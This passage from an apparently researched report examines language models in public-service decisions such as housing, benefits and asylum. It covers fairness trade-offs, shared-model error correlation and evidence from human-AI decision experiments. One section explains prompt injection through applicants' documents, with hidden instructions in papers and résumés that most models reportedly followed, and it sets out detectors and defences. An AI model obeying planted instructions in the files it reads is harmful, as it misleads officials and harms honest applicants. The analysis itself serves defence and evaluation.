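A lawyer for group B could object that 40 per cent of group A got a home and only 20 per cent of group B did. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb, the *four-fifths rule*, under which they may investigate when one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's and the difference is statistically significant. Here group B's rate is 50 per cent of group A's.

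Families in group B who needed a home and were refused one have a different complaint, that the module makes this mistake about twice as often in their group. It refused 30 of the 190 households in need in group A (16 per cent) and 40 of the 120 in group B (33 per cent).

When need is more common in one group and the module makes mistakes, no design can make its answers indicate the same likelihood of need in both groups and also make both kinds of error equally common in each. With ten more homes, even a perfect module would lead the office to house 38 per cent of group A and 24 per cent of group B, which fails the four-fifths test. The office has to decide which inequality it can justify. For scarce housing, wrongful refusals of people in need seem the most important, but they are also the hardest to count because the office rarely learns what happened to people it turned away.

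All these figures depend on a correct measure of need. If the office used past costs in the "real need" row, the module could look fair while sicker people in one group lost out, as happened with the American hospital software.

Overall averages can also hide gaps between groups in individual jobs or schemes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million job applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. Its software scored applicants on online games, not on text. Overall, it recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when each position was tested separately, about 11 per cent of positions failed the rule for Black applicants. A council with several housing schemes would likewise need to check each one.

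### When every agency uses the same model

A wrongful refusal does less harm if the applicant can try elsewhere. Suppose five charities each refuse 10 per cent of eligible applicants by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, only one eligible applicant in 100,000 is refused by all five. If all five use the same module on the same file and it makes the same mistakes each time, the total number of mistakes is unchanged, but they all fall on the same people, and one eligible applicant in ten is refused by all five.

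Of the applicants in the pymetrics records who applied for four positions, the software rejected 10 per cent for all four. If the decisions had been independent, the average rejection rate of 42 per cent would have produced a figure of about 3 per cent. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected for all ten, which was also more than chance would predict.

Bommasani and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to large American firms and repeated rejections were about as common as chance predicts. They suggest that the excess may be specific to screening by a single vendor. But the invented applicants were designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and weaker ones would get more rejections even from unconnected employers. The software also reused an applicant's game results for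 330 days, so the repeated rejections came partly from shared data. Agencies that share the same medical letter would have that problem even if they used different models.

Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time in the first set and 42 per cent in the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33 and 13 per cent of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

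*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, 87 per cent, for how often models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer. Some of this overlap comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer would mislead people too. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

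*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The human figures came from earlier research, so the gap may partly reflect different questions.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market with real résumés. Twenty firms with the same vacancy each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, although some of them were a poor fit for the job.

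Shared models also had advantages. When every firm used the same one, the best-ranked applicants received many offers and could choose among them, so those who found work got jobs they liked better. People who could send only a few applications were also less disadvantaged. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues more generally that the common objections to shared algorithms either fail or are not decisive. But applicants can choose among offers only if there are several employers. Someone who claims unemployment or disability benefit usually has only one agency to apply to, so if its module misreads her file, she can't take the claim elsewhere.

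## Can applicants influence the result through what they submit?

Applicants, and people acting for or against them, write much of the evidence an office relies on. In the housing office, the applicant fills in the form, her solicitor writes the covering letter, and her landlord supplies a reference that may help him get rid of her. All of them want a particular result. Officials have always had to allow for this, but a language model has a further weakness, because it can treat part of the evidence as an instruction from the office.

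### Why evidence can work as an instruction

The model receives the office's instructions and the case file as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark where the file begins and train the model to give the office's words priority, but nothing in the model enforces the boundary. If someone adds an instruction to the model in a letter, the model may follow it, which security researchers call *prompt injection*. An official who noticed the instruction would see at once that it came from the applicant's side.

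David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection, in which people typed database commands into boxes meant for ordinary data. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, because they don't distinguish commands from data. An agency should therefore expect some attempts to work.

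### From clearer writing to planted text

Most of what applicants do to improve their chances is legitimate. A woman who can only write that stairs are "very hard" might ask a chatbot to help her explain that she lives on the third floor and cannot climb them. The office should welcome the resulting letter because it is clearer and still true. An adviser might also put the stairs in the first paragraph and leave out the rent arrears for the landlord to mention. Such strategic emphasis is also normal, though it can mislead an office that hears only one side.

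Applicants can forge evidence to change the facts it presents, for example by altering the date on an eviction notice or using an image generator to make a doctor's letter. They can also plant text aimed at the software, usually hidden from human readers. This text can be an instruction to the model or a false fact, such as a qualification the applicant doesn't have.

### Do models prefer machine-written text?

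Honest use of a chatbot can still distort the result if the module's scores depend on writing style. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito et al., 2024) tested whether models prefer model-written text. In the final version of the experiment, five models each wrote descriptions of 109 products, 100 research abstracts and 250 film plots. The same models then chose between a machine-written description and a human one, with each pair presented in both orders.

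Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices. For products, the models picked GPT-4's description over the human one 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while human judges picked it 36 per cent of the time. Averaged over all the combinations, models chose the machine-written text about 78 per cent of the time for products, but 63 per cent for films and 61 per cent for abstracts. The product figures may overstate the problem for letters to a housing office, since these are not adverts. The models are also at least two years old.

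Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found a similar preference in job applications. They had seven models produce new versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common, then simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés.

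If that advantage carried over to housing and half of the 1,000 applicants used a chatbot, the chatbot users would get about 165 to 185 of the 300 places, and the other half, with the same needs, would get about 115 to 135.

Applicants probably don't need to guess which model the office uses. The shortlist figures compare machine-written résumés with human ones, so they don't show what happens to applicants who used a different model from the office's. When Xu and colleagues compared résumé versions written by different models, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had no consistent preference. Żatuchin estimated that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preference for machine-written text would predict, with an uncertainty range of −0.8 to 4.6 points.

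The office can reduce the bias but perhaps not remove it. Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore where a résumé came from, or combined their votes with those of smaller models. These changes cut the bias against human-written résumés by 17 to 63 per cent. Polished writing may also sway officials. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that people don't always prefer human-written text, particularly when they can't tell who wrote it.

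### Hidden instructions in research papers

The best-known cases of planted text come from peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers much as a grant panel judges applications. In July 2025, Nikkei reported hidden instructions in 17 papers from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to *Hidden AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Papers Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025). The instructions were aimed at reviewers who gave papers to a chatbot. *Nature* then found 18 such papers, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*.

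Institutions disagreed about how serious this was. The Decoder (2025) reports that a professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the practice unacceptable and said that one paper would be withdrawn. Waseda University in Japan defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, called it misconduct in its *Publication Ethics* statement, even though its reviewers were not allowed to use AI, and compared it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. The organisers found a handful of cases among accepted papers. They reported the authors to the conference's oversight committee but did not reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away.

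The following year, ICML's organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. A chatbot that followed the instructions would leave a trace in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1 per cent of all reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers that 398 of these reviewers had submitted.

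In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instructions more than 80 per cent of the time. This is worrying for any agency that feeds applicants' documents to a model. The instructions affected only the wording of a review. A model might be less likely to change its verdict, although *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites controlled studies in which hidden instructions raised papers' ratings.

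### What job applicants hide

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged about 1 per cent for hidden text. In more than 90 per cent of the flagged résumés, the hidden text contained extra qualifications, most often lists of skills, and no instructions.

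Applicants were hiding content in their résumés before employers used chatbots. In the dataset that goes back furthest, the share of résumés with hidden content was 0.6 to 0.8 per cent from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 per cent in late 2025. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports that the number of such résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. But their share in the dataset for those months fell from about 1.5 to 1 per cent, so the increase reflects a larger total number of résumés.

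The researchers did not test whether the hidden text got anyone an interview. The laboratory study *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that planted self-praise helped most when candidates were alike and few of them used it. Households near the housing office's cut-off, where small gains matter most, are alike in this sense.

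### Forged evidence in insurance claims

Insurers pay many claims based on photographs, which current image generators can fake. VentaVid's *AI-Generated Insurance Fraud* (2026), a vendor's review of 18 national markets, found no measurement of the share of claim photographs that are AI-generated or edited. VentaVid traced a popular estimate of 20 to 30 per cent to two blog posts, which cited a publication that is no longer available.

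The best measurement found covers only reused pictures. In 2023, Verisk, a company that sells image checks, reported that 0.26 per cent of 768,000 claim images were duplicates, with one photograph appearing in 44 claims.

Figures for all fraud can easily be mistaken for figures for AI fraud. OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes more than £230 million of fraudulent claims in 2025 to AI tools. Recamara, in *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud*, reports that the total covers every kind of suspected fraud, in more than 18,400 claims. 2025 was also the first year Aviva's figures included Direct Line, an insurer it had bought. The OECD entry's summary is labelled "AI generated", so a model may have made the mistake.

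Many published cases involve simpler forgeries. Some fraudsters take a photograph of a wrecked car from a salvage website and change the number plate, and others alter the date on a genuine picture. Software that checks only for AI-generated images could miss both.

### What each defence leaves open

An office can limit the module's output to fixed fields, each with a set list of permitted values. Planted text then can't make the module write a glowing recommendation, but it can still change which value the module picks. On the official's screen, "medical need: 1" looks the same whether it came from the physiotherapist or from a hidden line. Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants put qualifications in hidden text partly because software that sorts a résumé into fields will probably discard a stray instruction but keep a listed skill.

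Comparing the visible page with the text the computer extracts works better against hidden text. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. One finds text with suspicious formatting and asks a model whether someone hid it deliberately. About 86 per cent of the résumés it flagged contained deliberately hidden text. The other shows a model pictures of the pages alongside the extracted text. Its flags were correct 93 per cent of the time, but it cost 134 times as much to run.

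The number of cases that both detectors missed is uncertain. The researchers checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both had cleared and found no hidden text. But if 3 per cent of the cleared résumés, or around 1,800, had contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would still have included none of them about one time in 20. By comparison, the detectors correctly identified roughly 700 résumés with hidden text.

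Filters that look only for suspicious wording did much worse. Two existing filters found 7 per cent or less of the résumés with hidden text, and a third found 87 per cent but also flagged nearly every honest résumé. The housing office could instead give the module only a picture of each page, which would remove most text that an official can't see. But this would bring back recognition errors, and it wouldn't stop applicants from lying in the visible text.

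Checking claims against independent records can catch a false fact however it got into the file. The office could ask the court whether it issued an eviction notice, or the clinic whether it wrote a letter. This is probably the best defence against forgery, but it works only for facts that someone else has recorded, and no database can confirm that an applicant cannot climb her stairs today. People who have moved often or recently arrived in the country may also have few records to check.

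The last defence is to stop the model that reads the file from taking actions. David C recommends that while a model processes text from an outsider, it should have no more access than that outsider. The housing module should therefore be unable to open other files, send letters or change the queue. If it compares two households' files, text in one could also affect how it treats the other, so the office would do better to extract the facts from each file separately before comparing them.

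These limits can't protect the recommendation, which is what a dishonest applicant wants to change. If officials follow the recommendation without opening the applicant's file, denying the module access to the queue offers little protection.

### The cost to honest applicants

Applicants with a good chatbot or a paid adviser may do better than others with the same needs. The office could narrow the gap by offering everyone the same help with writing. Penalising letters that look machine-written would be a poor alternative, because it would hurt people who use a chatbot to overcome weak literacy or a language barrier. It would also penalise some people who wrote their own letters, because even skilled readers make mistakes. The 19 annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* were unusually good at telling human from machine text, but they were still wrong about one time in eight.

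Fraud screening can do more serious harm. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 housing applications contain a forged document, and a screening tool catches nine of them but also flags 5 per cent of the honest applications. It flags about 59 households, about 50 of them honest. If the office sets all 59 aside until it has filled the 300 places, those honest households have no chance of getting one. Michigan's false fraud accusations against unemployment claimants show how serious such errors can be.

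Insurers also flag many more claims than they pursue. VentaVid reports that Italian insurers flagged 613,728 motor liability claims in 2024 and took 292,170 of them forward for investigation. Italy recorded 29 criminal convictions that year, though an insurer can establish fraud without a prosecution.

Even real hidden text doesn't prove the applicant meant to cheat. One of the résumé researchers told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates without knowing what they contained. The organisers of NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in papers in 2026 to catch reviewers who used AI. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He withdrew the objection only after finding hidden text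 in a second paper.

A housing official who finds hidden text can show it to the applicant and ask where it came from. The applicant can keep her place in the queue while she answers. If the text came from a template, the official can remove it and run the module again on the rest.

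## Do officials decide better with AI assistance?

An error in the module's output harms an applicant only if an official acts on it. Officials might catch most errors, or they might accept them and reject correct advice. To find out, researchers have to compare how officials decide the same cases with and without the tool. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs in social services* that little research of this kind has involved professionals in government or charities. Their own experiment tested caseworkers' knowledge of SNAP rules, and a trial in Colorado tested how well unemployment adjudicators wrote questions to claimants and employers. Neither measured whether more of the right people got benefits, so both are indirect evidence about decisions.

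### The Colorado trial

Magesh and colleagues built a question-drafting tool for adjudicators. An adjudicator picks from suggested topics or types an instruction, then edits, deletes or adds to the draft questions. Good questions should let adjudicators settle a claim in fewer rounds.

Claimants' data had to stay on the agency's own computers, so the researchers used a small open model, Llama-3-8B. They trained it on 46,000 examples from the work of adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. A larger, newer model might well write better questions, but other agencies with confidential records may face the same restriction.

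Eight adjudicators worked through 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator used the tool one week and not the next, so that differences in skill between adjudicators wouldn't skew the comparison. They produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the agency's quality assurance team and senior management then made 1,598 comparisons, each between two drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them.

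The tool saved an average of 4 seconds per draft, which would add up to just over an hour across 1,000 claims. If the tool made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 80 per cent of the time (p = 0.8). Adjudicators said that the tool helped them confirm quickly that a simple claim needed little work. On complex claims, they used the time they gained to edit the draft.

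Questionnaires averaged 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it (p = 0.002). This could mean that adjudicators covered more of the important points, or that claimants had more to answer for no benefit. Adjudicators sent questions on 87 per cent of claims either way. The reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with and without the tool (p = 0.37), but a trial with eight adjudicators could easily miss a modest benefit.

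### How the tool beat the old questionnaires without helping

The reviewers also compared the model's unedited drafts with the questionnaires that adjudicators had originally sent. An agency that had run only this test would probably have bought the tool, because the reviewers preferred the model's drafts in 54 per cent of comparisons and the adjudicators' questionnaires in 31 per cent, and rated the two equal in 14 per cent.

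The other comparisons explain why it made so little difference in the trial:

| Drafts compared | Reviewers' preference | p-value | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with the tool, or adjudicator alone | No clear preference | 0.37 | 750 |
| Model alone, or historical | Model, 54% to 31% | 0.1 | 90 |
| Adjudicator alone in the trial, or historical | Adjudicator in the trial, 56% to 26% | 0.001 | 105 |
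| Adjudicator with the tool, or model alone | Adjudicator with the tool | below 0.001 | 202 |

Working without AI, the adjudicators in the trial beat the historical questionnaires by a slightly wider margin than the model did, so the tool had little left to improve. Reviewers also preferred the adjudicators' unaided drafts to the model's. These results suggest that the trial adjudicators did best, with or without the tool, followed by the model alone and then the historical questionnaires.

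Magesh and colleagues are a little generous to the model in places. They write that it "significantly outperformed" the historical questionnaires, but the p-value of 0.1 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also conclude that it performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator under ideal conditions, although their reviewers favoured the adjudicators.

Adjudicators wrote better questions in the trial than adjudicators had written in real life, and Magesh and colleagues suggest three reasons. First, Colorado chose the participants partly by interest and availability, so they may have been better than average. If so, the tool might still help weaker colleagues. Second, the trial had no backlog, and participants saw all the relevant information on one screen. An agency could copy the screen without buying any AI, but it can't easily remove the backlog. Third, people often take more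 care when they know that someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). If that explains the result, almost any pilot would appear to improve the work for a while.

Magesh and colleagues expect the tool to improve quality in practice, especially when an agency takes on many new staff during a crisis, but the trial didn't test this. It is plausible, because hurried beginners may write worse questions than the model does. However, staff under pressure might also send the model's drafts unedited, and the reviewers clearly preferred the edited ones.

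### Two adjudicators who did better

The tool seemed to help some adjudicators. After the trial, two said it had often helped them find topics they would otherwise have missed. These two asked 1.1 more questions on average with the tool, and reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts to their unaided ones (p < 0.001, from 96 comparisons). Reviewers saw no difference between the assisted and unaided drafts of the five who said the tool had helped only rarely or sometimes.

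Without the tool, the two adjudicators' drafts were clearly worse than their colleagues', but with it the gap disappeared. If this held more widely, the tool could reduce the "benefits roulette".

However, the finding comes from two adjudicators. Ninety-six comparisons can show fairly reliably that these two wrote better questions with the tool, but they are weak evidence about adjudicators in general. Both results also use the same unaided drafts. If the two adjudicators happened to write some poor ones, that would create a gap with their colleagues and make the tool appear to close it. Magesh and colleagues take the result as a sign that the tool may help less experienced staff. But they grouped the adjudicators by how helpful each one found the tool, and they describe all eight as relatively experienced.

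The finding also covers only the questions adjudicators send. Two adjudicators could send equally good questions and still disagree about whether the answers amount to good cause.

### Did the adjudicators trust the tool too much?

Magesh and colleagues found little sign of automation bias or under-reliance. Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged 22 per cent of the time and discarded it 1 per cent. They usually edited it, and the reviewers thought the result was better.

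This shows that the adjudicators were paying attention, but someone can edit a draft and still overlook a flaw, such as a missing question. To measure automation bias, researchers need to know when the tool is wrong and what the person would have done without it. Colorado's follow-up questions have no single right answer, so the trial couldn't measure automation bias.

### The SNAP experiment

Gosciak and colleagues could measure accuracy because their questions had right answers. They recruited 125 caseworkers from California charities who help people apply for SNAP and a dozen or more other programmes. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions based on mistakes that government staff often make. One asks whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A pensioner on Social Security can, but a younger client with no disability can't.

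The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. They varied the share of correct suggestions from 53 per cent (24 of the 45 questions) to 100 per cent.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Score from copying every suggestion | Caseworkers' actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | – | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 63% | 57% |
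| 80–93% | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 98% | 76% |

The third column shows the average accuracy of the chatbots each group saw. Even poor chatbots raised scores, and the best raised them by 27 percentage points. But every group would have done better by copying every suggestion, and the better the chatbot, the more marks caseworkers lost by overruling it. On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot still got only 65 per cent right.

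Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", because caseworkers' scores seem to level off once the chatbot is about 80 per cent accurate. The shortfall is well established, but the levelling-off is less certain. They also fitted a straight line, in which each extra point of chatbot accuracy adds 0.565 points to the caseworkers' score. The line predicts scores of 57, 71 and 77 per cent for the three groups, all within three points of the actual scores. Caseworkers' scores may therefore keep rising at this rate as chatbots become more accurate.

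Caseworkers' lack of trust in the chatbots, which the study gives as the cause, was a smaller problem than their inability to tell a good chatbot from a bad one. They underestimated the chatbots slightly, guessing on average that 76 per cent of the suggestions were right when the true figure was 86 per cent. But the correlation between the accuracy they perceived and the accuracy they got was 0.04, close to zero. How often they agreed with the chatbot depended mostly on their own habits, and hardly at all on its quality. Simply asking staff to trust the tool more would therefore make them accept more of its mistakes too.

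### What a wrong suggestion costs

Three questions appeared in every version of the test, with a right suggestion for some caseworkers and a wrong one for others. Caseworkers working alone answered 58 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 82 per cent for those who saw a right suggestion and 25 per cent for those who saw a wrong one. Wrong suggestions therefore changed at least 33 in every 100 answers from right to wrong, which is automation bias. The same group of caseworkers also rejected 18 per cent of the right suggestions, which is under-reliance.

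Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds. Right suggestions helped little on these questions because caseworkers usually knew the answer. In a regression across all the questions, a right suggestion raised accuracy on easy ones by about 6 percentage points, while a wrong one lowered it by about 54. A chatbot would therefore have to be right nine times in ten on easy questions to avoid lowering average accuracy, since 0.9 × 6 = 0.1 × 54.

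Wrong suggestions do less harm on hard questions. Caseworkers working alone got only 22 per cent of these right, so a wrong suggestion could lower their accuracy by at most 22 points, while a right one raised it by about 45. A chatbot that was right just a third of the time would leave their accuracy roughly unchanged. An agency therefore can't judge whether a chatbot will help from its overall accuracy alone. The agency also has to know whether the chatbot makes its mistakes on questions that staff would have answered correctly.

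The exact figures for easy questions are uncertain because only four of those questions appeared with a wrong suggestion. The wrong suggestions may also have been unusually convincing. The researchers generated suggestions in advance with GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. They and SNAP experts then picked the most helpful correct suggestion for each question and, where they could, the most plausible wrong one. Caseworkers did not have to write prompts or sort through rambling replies. When the researchers tested a real chatbot built for these caseworkers, it answered 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76 per cent without the answer options.

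As an attention check, participants were instructed partway through to choose an answer they would normally have avoided, and 37 per cent missed the instruction. But inattention doesn't explain the results. Among those who passed the check, the average was 50 per cent without a chatbot, 59 per cent with a poor one, 76 per cent with a middling one and 77 per cent with a good one.

An agency would probably see a gain of less than 27 points. The researchers asked the caseworkers in the study to answer without Google, manuals or other outside help, but nearly half said they used Google more than once a day at work. A fairer comparison would be with caseworkers who could look things up. The participants also advise applicants rather than decide their claims, and they worked from a short description of each client. Someone who has to find the facts in a 60-page file may have even more trouble spotting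 a bad suggestion.

### People with AI often do worse than AI alone

Other experiments show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people did a task with generative AI. They put all the results on one scale:

g = (average score with AI − average score without AI) / standard deviation

People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores usually vary) higher than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person with AI would outscore about 70 per cent of people without it. But 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, could also be compared with the AI working alone. In these, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

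An earlier analysis by the same three researchers, from 2024, found similar results, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against whichever of the people or the AI did better alone. It covered mostly older kinds of AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* gives an example from that work, in which people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

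 *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) calls this a "performance paradox", but simple arithmetic explains it.

Suppose the housing module gets a share *a* of its files right. The official overrules a share *o* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. Together they get this share right:

a × (1 − o) + (1 − a) × c

Suppose the module is right on 90 per cent of files, and the official overrules 8 per cent of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones. The final decisions would then be right on about 88 per cent of files (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.5). That is better than the official would do alone if she were right 83 per cent of the time, but worse than the module's 90 per cent.

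An official improves on the module only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. If the module is right 90 per cent of the time, she has to be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, and at 98 per cent, more than 49 times as likely. On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, the SNAP caseworkers rejected 27 per cent of the right suggestions and gave the correct answer despite a wrong suggestion only about a fifth of the time. At those rates, they would have improved only on a chatbot that was wrong more often than right.

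In Colorado, the people were better than the model, and their edits improved its drafts. This fits the 2024 analysis. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), that analysis found that people working with AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combining the two also tended to worsen performance on decisions and improve it on creating content. But the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction, so the pattern does not always hold.

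The 2026 figures have weaknesses too. Small experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when failed experiments go unpublished. The comparison with "the better of the two" also slightly understates how well the combination does, because whichever did better alone may have done so partly by luck. If people and AI were equally good and each group had 50 scores, picking the higher scorer would by itself create a shortfall of about 0.08, which is too small to explain the whole loss of 0.35. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced that loss to 0.20.

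Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to search for the papers and extract the numbers, and checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor of the result at any one agency. People gained more when they and the AI handled different parts of a task, and when the AI explained its output. But the researchers looked at many such features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they treat these findings as ideas to test.

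The housing office can't assume that adding an official to an accurate module will make its decisions more accurate. But it might reasonably accept a few more mistakes in exchange for someone who can hear an applicant's objection. The comparison measures only average performance, which isn't enough to conclude that the module should decide alone.

### Clinicians and judges

There is less evidence from professionals who work with records. Magesh and colleagues cite a 2024 randomised trial by Hayden Baker and colleagues, in which ChatGPT helped with clinical notes. The AI-generated notes were longer and often better, but were prone to factual errors and didn't clearly save physicians time. Colorado's questionnaires also got longer but were no quicker to write. In the experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors missed at least two-thirds of the planted errors, so professional training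 doesn't seem to protect against automation bias.

There is even less evidence from courts. Magesh and colleagues mention an influential experiment, published by Kosuke Imai and colleagues in 2023, that tested algorithm-assisted pretrial decisions with a single judge. The algorithm produced a risk score, which is much easier to check than a summary of a long file.

### What each kind of test can tell an agency

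Staff surveys are the easiest test to run. They can show whether staff will use a tool and which parts annoy them, but not whether it improves their decisions. All eight Colorado adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Half thought it saved them time, though the average saving was close to zero. In the SNAP experiment, three-quarters of the caseworkers who saw suggestions found them very or extremely helpful, yet they couldn't judge how accurate their chatbot was. In an experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues, cited by Magesh and colleagues, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but were more confident that it was secure.

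Before-and-after comparisons cover real work, with its backlogs and interruptions, but they can't separate the tool's effect from that of everything else that changed at the same time. The resulting error can be large. In Colorado, adjudicators without the tool improved on the historical questionnaires at least as much as the model did. Other changes may also explain the shorter evaluation times and fewer appeals in Portugal's funding programmes.

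A randomised trial in a sandbox, which uses old or invented cases instead of live ones, can isolate the effect of the tool. It also lets researchers do things that would be wrong with real applicants, such as deliberately showing caseworkers false advice. But no applicant is waiting for a payment, and staff usually have more time than they would at work. Colorado's trial questionnaires never went to a claimant or an employer, so we don't know whether the extra half a question would have led to a quicker or fairer decision.

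Magesh and colleagues recommend measuring results in live use, such as the number of rounds of questions, the time to a decision and the rate of appeals. After launching the module, the housing office could keep Colorado's alternating-week design, with half its officials using the module one week and the other half the next. Reviewers could then check a sample of decisions made under a normal caseload, without knowing which ones had involved the module.

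## What has happened where such systems are in use?

Several agencies use such systems on real claims, but few have measured whether their decisions improved. Most of the evidence comes from pilots, appeal statistics, official testimony and answers to freedom of information requests. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has published more than most agencies.

### The asylum pilot

The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool produces short summaries of asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. In these interviews, claimants explain why they fear returning home, and the transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the tool runs on GPT-4o. The group campaigns on digital rights and wants the Home Office to suspend the tool.

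The Home Office tried an AI tool in two asylum decision-making units between May and October 2024. In its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials with the tool logged 334 cases and a comparison group logged 95. Those with the tool took an average of 23 minutes less to review each transcript, a saving of 32 per cent, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

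Technical specialists had checked every summary before these officials saw it, and had removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. The 23 minutes covers only the officials' reading time. If a specialist needed half an hour to compare a summary with its transcript, the pilot used more staff time than it saved.

Reviewers then assessed a sample of decisions from both groups and found that a similar proportion were sound. The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed decisions. But the evaluation doesn't report the proportions or the sample size. Even if the reviewers had assessed all 429 cases, they could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

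The Home Office also asked officials whether the summaries had influenced their decisions, and none of the 11 it interviewed thought so. This is weak evidence, since the SNAP caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Officials also can't report how their decisions were affected by a fact that the summary left out.

The summaries had no source links, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some officials said the missing links were why the summaries saved them little time. In a survey after the first phase, 77 per cent of respondents said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent said it gave them the right amount of information.

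Another 23 per cent were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people answered the survey, so this figure, which critics often quote, probably represents six officials. In the second phase, six of the 45 officials replied, and the Home Office left their answers out.

The evaluation recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout, monitoring its accuracy closely and then evaluating it on a larger scale.

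### After the rollout

In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked for the error rates of the asylum tools. Alex Norris, the minister responsible, gave the pilot's figures of 9 and 23 per cent in a written answer headed *Asylum* (2026). The tool went live a week later. In a second answer, also headed *Asylum* (2026), Norris said that the Home Office was still setting out how it would evaluate the tool and collect feedback.

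The first figures from live use come from a freedom of information response. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that Home Office specialists had checked 203 summaries since the rollout. They passed 139 and failed 45, or 22 per cent. The other 19 have no stated result, though some may have been flagged for a second opinion. Summaries that failed or raised concerns went to a second review, which 30 of the 56 failed.

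| | 2024 pilot | Live use from April 2026 |
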